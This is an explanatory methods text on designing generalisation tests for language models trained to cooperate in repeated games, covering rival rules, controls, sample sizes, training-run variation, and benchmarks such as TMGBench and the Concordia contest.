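A test of generalisation needs prompts on which the rule a model was meant to learn gives a different answer from other rules that also fit its training. Suppose researchers train a model to cooperate conditionally in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with a partner that copies the model's previous move. Throughout training, the same two letters stand for the actions, and the cooperative action comes first in the payoff table. The players soon settle into mutual cooperation, so the partner has just cooperated in 95% of the training prompts.

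### The intended rule and its rivals

"Cooperate conditionally" is too vague to test in a new game, because it doesn't say which action counts as cooperating or what to do after a defection. A more precise version has three parts:

1. The cooperative action is the one that pays both players more when both choose it.
2. If the partner has just cooperated, cooperate.
3. If the partner has just defected, choose the action that earns more if the partner defects again.

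In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the third part means defecting. Four simpler rules would also have done well in training. A model that always cooperates, or always picks the first label, would be right in 95 of 100 prompts, and one that copies its partner's last move would be right in all of them. A model that cooperates at random 95 per cent of the time would be right in about 90 per cent of prompts, and its overall cooperation rate would be exactly right.

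The table shows how often each rule leads to cooperation, in per cent. In Harmony (R = 3, S = 1, T = 2, P = 0), cooperating earns more whatever the partner does.

| Game | Partner's last move | First label | Intended rule | Always cooperate | Pick first label | Copy last move | Fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate | cooperate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
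| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate | defect | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | defect | cooperate | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | defect | defect | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Harmony | defect | cooperate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Harmony | defect | defect | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The first row is the usual training case, and researchers can learn almost nothing from it because all five rules give nearly the same answer. Only the Harmony rows separate the intended rule from copying, and the right answer in those rows depends on what the trainers want. If they want the model to punish every defection, even when this lowers its own payoff, copying is the right answer. The trainers have to decide this before they see the results.

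Real models often mix several cues, so it helps to reduce the six rates to three differences, in percentage points:

| Difference in cooperation rate | Intended rule | Always cooperate | Pick first label | Copy last move | Fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, after cooperation minus after defection | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative label first minus second | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
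| After defection, Harmony minus Prisoner's Dilemma | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that copies its partner in 60 per cent of prompts and otherwise cooperates would score 60, 0 and 0. It has learned to respond to its partner but not to the payoffs.

The test can rule out only the rival explanations on the list. For example, a model might treat the cooperative action as the one that earns less when the players choose differently. This rule picks the right action in both games above but the wrong one in Deadlock, where both players do better if they both choose the other action. Adding Deadlock to the test would reveal a model that uses this rule.

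The human experiment that Cera Palatsi and colleagues repeated with language models shows why the choice of games matters. The experiment used 121 games, with R fixed at 10, P fixed at 5, S ranging from 0 to 10 and T ranging from 5 to 15. A player who hopes for the best outcome cooperates if R is larger than T. A player who wants to avoid the worst outcome cooperates if S is larger than P. Both players have the same average cooperation rate, 55 of the 121 games, but they make different choices in 60 games.

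In 19 games in the grid, both of these players cooperate, and so do players who always cooperate and players who cooperate only if S is at least as large as T, so those games separate none of the rules. Cera Palatsi and colleagues also preregistered predictions for games outside the grid, before anyone had collected human data. Researchers can preregister a table of rival rules in the same way, so that they can't reinterpret the intended rule to fit the results.

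### Controls and the errors they prevent

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Random labels and random order of rows and columns | Mistaking a preference for a letter or position for a response to payoffs |
| Fresh payoffs in every prompt | Mistaking memorised answers for a rule |
| No names of games | Crediting the training with textbook knowledge |
| The untrained model, on the same prompts | Crediting the training with behaviour the model already had |
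| A model trained on shuffled answers | Mistaking practice with the format, or a general shift towards cooperation, for the intended rule |
| Several training runs | Treating one lucky or unlucky run as typical |
| A fixed-rate baseline | Mistaking a good average for the ability to tell cases apart |

A test should separately randomise the letters that label the actions and the rows and columns of the payoff table. Tennant and colleagues' models relied on order, but this was visible only when the rows and columns were both reversed. The alphabetically earlier letter should stand for cooperation in half of the prompts, because a model could also rely on alphabetical order.

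Fresh payoffs are easy to generate. Choosing four different whole numbers from 0 to 19 gives 4,845 possible Prisoner's Dilemmas, and the same number of Harmony games with the payoff order given above. The test should not name the games, because Nie and colleagues' untrained model did well only on famous games.

For the shuffled control, the researchers keep the same prompts and answers but pair them at random. The model is still trained on the same format and overall cooperation rate, but the answers no longer depend on the partner's last move. The control works poorly with the training set described here, because 95 of every 100 answers are "cooperate" and shuffling leaves about nine in ten prompts with the answer they already had. A training set with equal numbers of cooperating and defecting partners would make the control much more informative. It would also stop "always cooperate" from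 fitting the training data.

The fixed-rate baseline should use the single cooperation rate that fits the test best. The intended rule calls for cooperation in four of the six test cases, so the best rate is 67 per cent, which gives an average squared error of 0.22. A model that always cooperates has an error of 0.33. A trained model with an error of 0.25 would beat the model that always cooperates but do worse than the fixed-rate baseline, which ignores the prompt.

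Caiata and colleagues used many of these controls, but they trained only one copy of each model per game, so their results can't show how much would change if they repeated the same training.

### How many answers are enough?

The number of answers depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two cooperation rates, the number needed for each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

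A difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The 0.84 adds enough margin to give an 80 per cent chance of reaching that threshold, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. For a change from 0.72 to 0.67, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.2211) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,326

The researchers need roughly 1,300 answers per condition to detect the change. With 300, the number Lore and colleagues used, they would have only about a 27 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting a fall from 0.72 to 0.52 would take about 90.

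Comparing the trained model with the untrained one requires more answers. To test whether training increased the effect of the partner's last move by 5 percentage points, researchers have to estimate four rates instead of two. If all four are near 0.7, they need about 2,600 answers for each rate.

The 1,300 answers should come from prompts with different payoff tables. If they all come from one prompt, they give a precise estimate of the model's behaviour on that prompt but little evidence of how it behaves in other versions of the game.

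### Why more answers can't replace more training runs

Cooperation rates also vary between runs of the same training. If their standard deviation is σ, and the researchers collect n answers from each of m runs, the standard error of the average is

√[(σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / m]

More answers shrink only the second term inside the round brackets. More runs shrink both.

Suppose σ is 0.03 and researchers want to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between the average cooperation rates of two training methods. For 80 per cent power, they need about ten runs of each method with 300 answers per run, or seven with 1,300. Even with unlimited answers, they would need six. These figures are slightly too low, because the normal approximation understates the uncertainty when there are few runs.

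Variation between runs can be much larger than this. In Nie and colleagues' games with five actions per player, the standard deviation between runs was 9 points after training on solver examples and 22 after training on rewards. They ran each method three times, but would have needed about eight runs of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 24-point gap between the two averages.

In the worked test, the researchers would calculate the three differences separately for each run and count each run as one observation. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) prove a similar result for comparisons across games. Once a few people have played each game, precision depends mainly on the number of games, because more answers to the same game don't reduce the variation between games.

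### Covering more games and stories

The worked test uses only two or three games. *TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) covers every type of game with two players, two actions each and no ties. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 576 combinations. Swapping the rows or columns of a payoff table doesn't change the game, so 144 types remain. For each type, GPT-4o wrote five stories on topics such as business, law and transport, and people then checked them.

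The models had to name every outcome that was a pure Nash equilibrium, or say that there was none. These are the percentages of fully correct answers for the games without stories:

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 93 | 93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99 | 99 |

o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on the plain games but were less accurate when the games were presented as stories. The largest drop was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in games with no pure equilibrium. It was right 86 per cent of the time on the plain versions, and less than a quarter as often with stories.

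The benchmark also checks for consistency. Most of the games have a mirror image in which the two players swap roles, and a model's answers should switch accordingly. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini often broke this symmetry in games with no pure equilibrium. Changing the order in which the prompt mentioned the players did not seem to fix this.

In a harder version, models had to solve three, five or ten games together, and an answer counted only if every game was right. Accuracy fell as the number of games grew, partly because each extra game added another chance to make a mistake. A model that solves 93 per cent of single games would get all ten right only 48 per cent of the time, even if its accuracy on each game stayed the same.

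TMGBench measures whether a model can find an equilibrium, not whether it is disposed to cooperate. It has no separate training set, so researchers using it to test a fine-tuned model would have to keep whole types of game, and their mirror images, out of training. Otherwise the model could be tested on a game it was trained on, with only the players reversed.

Wang and colleagues created new stories partly because familiar ones may appear in models' training data. But the 144 types come from a 2005 book, and the benchmark dates from 2024, so later models may have been trained on both. GPT-4o was also tested on stories it had written, which could have made them easier for it to understand.

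### Unfamiliar partners

The Concordia contest tested whether language-model agents could cooperate with partners they had not met. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 edition, in which 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so that no team could win just by using a stronger model. The teams wrote the surrounding program, which could handle memory, calculations and prompts.

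In the five settings, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. For two months, teams could test their agents on public scenarios and see their scores. The organisers then ran the final agents on 14 new scenarios with different places, times, partners and numbers of players.

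Each agent was tested in two roles. As a resident, copies of it made up the majority of a group, alongside a few outsiders. As a visitor, it was in the minority and had to deal with others who had their own way of behaving, so it couldn't rely on habits that only its copies share. Some groups offered no real opportunity to cooperate, so an agent that always cooperated could lose out.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

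Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the new ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have overfitted their agents to the public scenarios, but the new scenarios could also have been harder. Comparing the rational agent's scores on both sets of scenarios would help separate these explanations, because nobody had adjusted that agent in response to the public scores.

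The new scenarios also used the same five settings as the public ones, so they tested new versions of familiar problems more than new kinds of problem. They all used only text and a single model, which sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer.

The rankings depended heavily on the partners and the scoring method. The agent rated highest in the first round came last when the six finalists played each other, behind the rational agent. The eventual winner had placed anywhere from second to thirteenth in the first round, depending on how the organisers combined the results. Researchers testing a fine-tuned model should therefore fix the mix of partners before the test and report results for each kind of partner separately.

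### Choosing on some games and testing on others

Manning and Horton wanted to predict how people play games that nobody has played before. They wrote candidate prompts for GPT-4o instead of fine-tuning a model, chose the mixture of prompts that best matched human choices in one game, and then tested that mixture on other games.

In the first game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive the amount they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Asking for 20 is the safe choice, 19 is best if the other player asks for 20, 18 is best if the other asks for 19, and so on. The candidate prompts described people who think different numbers of steps ahead.

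Without such a prompt, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 per cent of its answers, while people mostly asked for 17 or 18. The best mixture of prompts reduced the KL divergence between the model's choices and people's choices from 2.7 to 0.3. In two variants with different payoffs, which were not used to choose the mixture, it reduced the divergence from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28.

For comparison, Manning and Horton also built a deliberately bad set of ten prompts, each telling the model always to pick one particular number. Mixed in the right proportions, these prompts matched the human choices in the first game perfectly, but in both variants of the game they predicted worse than GPT-4o with no special prompt. More data from the first game could not have exposed this problem. A student that memorises a cooperation rate for each training scenario would have the same problem.

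They then tested the chosen mixture on four new games with 955 people, and its error was 53 to 73 per cent lower than plain GPT-4o's. For a larger test, they created a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the conditions for earning it. They drew 1,500 of these at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. In the average game, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a standard model of how people reason about each other.

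The 1,500 games in the sample were drawn at random from a larger family, so the result applies to the whole family. It doesn't extend to games outside the family, such as a public goods game, or to models other than GPT-4o.

The early checks are weaker than the later ones. The first game and its two variants come from a 2012 paper, and Manning and Horton acknowledge that they can't rule out overlap with GPT-4o's training text. That paper also used all three games to argue that people think between zero and three steps ahead. The candidate prompts reflect this idea, so the variants were not completely independent of the choice of candidates. Nearly all of the 883,320 games in the larger test are new, so memorisation is much less likely to explain its results.

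The researchers in the worked example could use the same method by drawing their payoff tables at random from the 4,845 Prisoner's Dilemmas and 4,845 Harmony games. A good result would then apply to all 9,690 tables. If they also wanted to make claims about the Stag Hunt or Deadlock, they would have to add those games to the family before drawing the sample.
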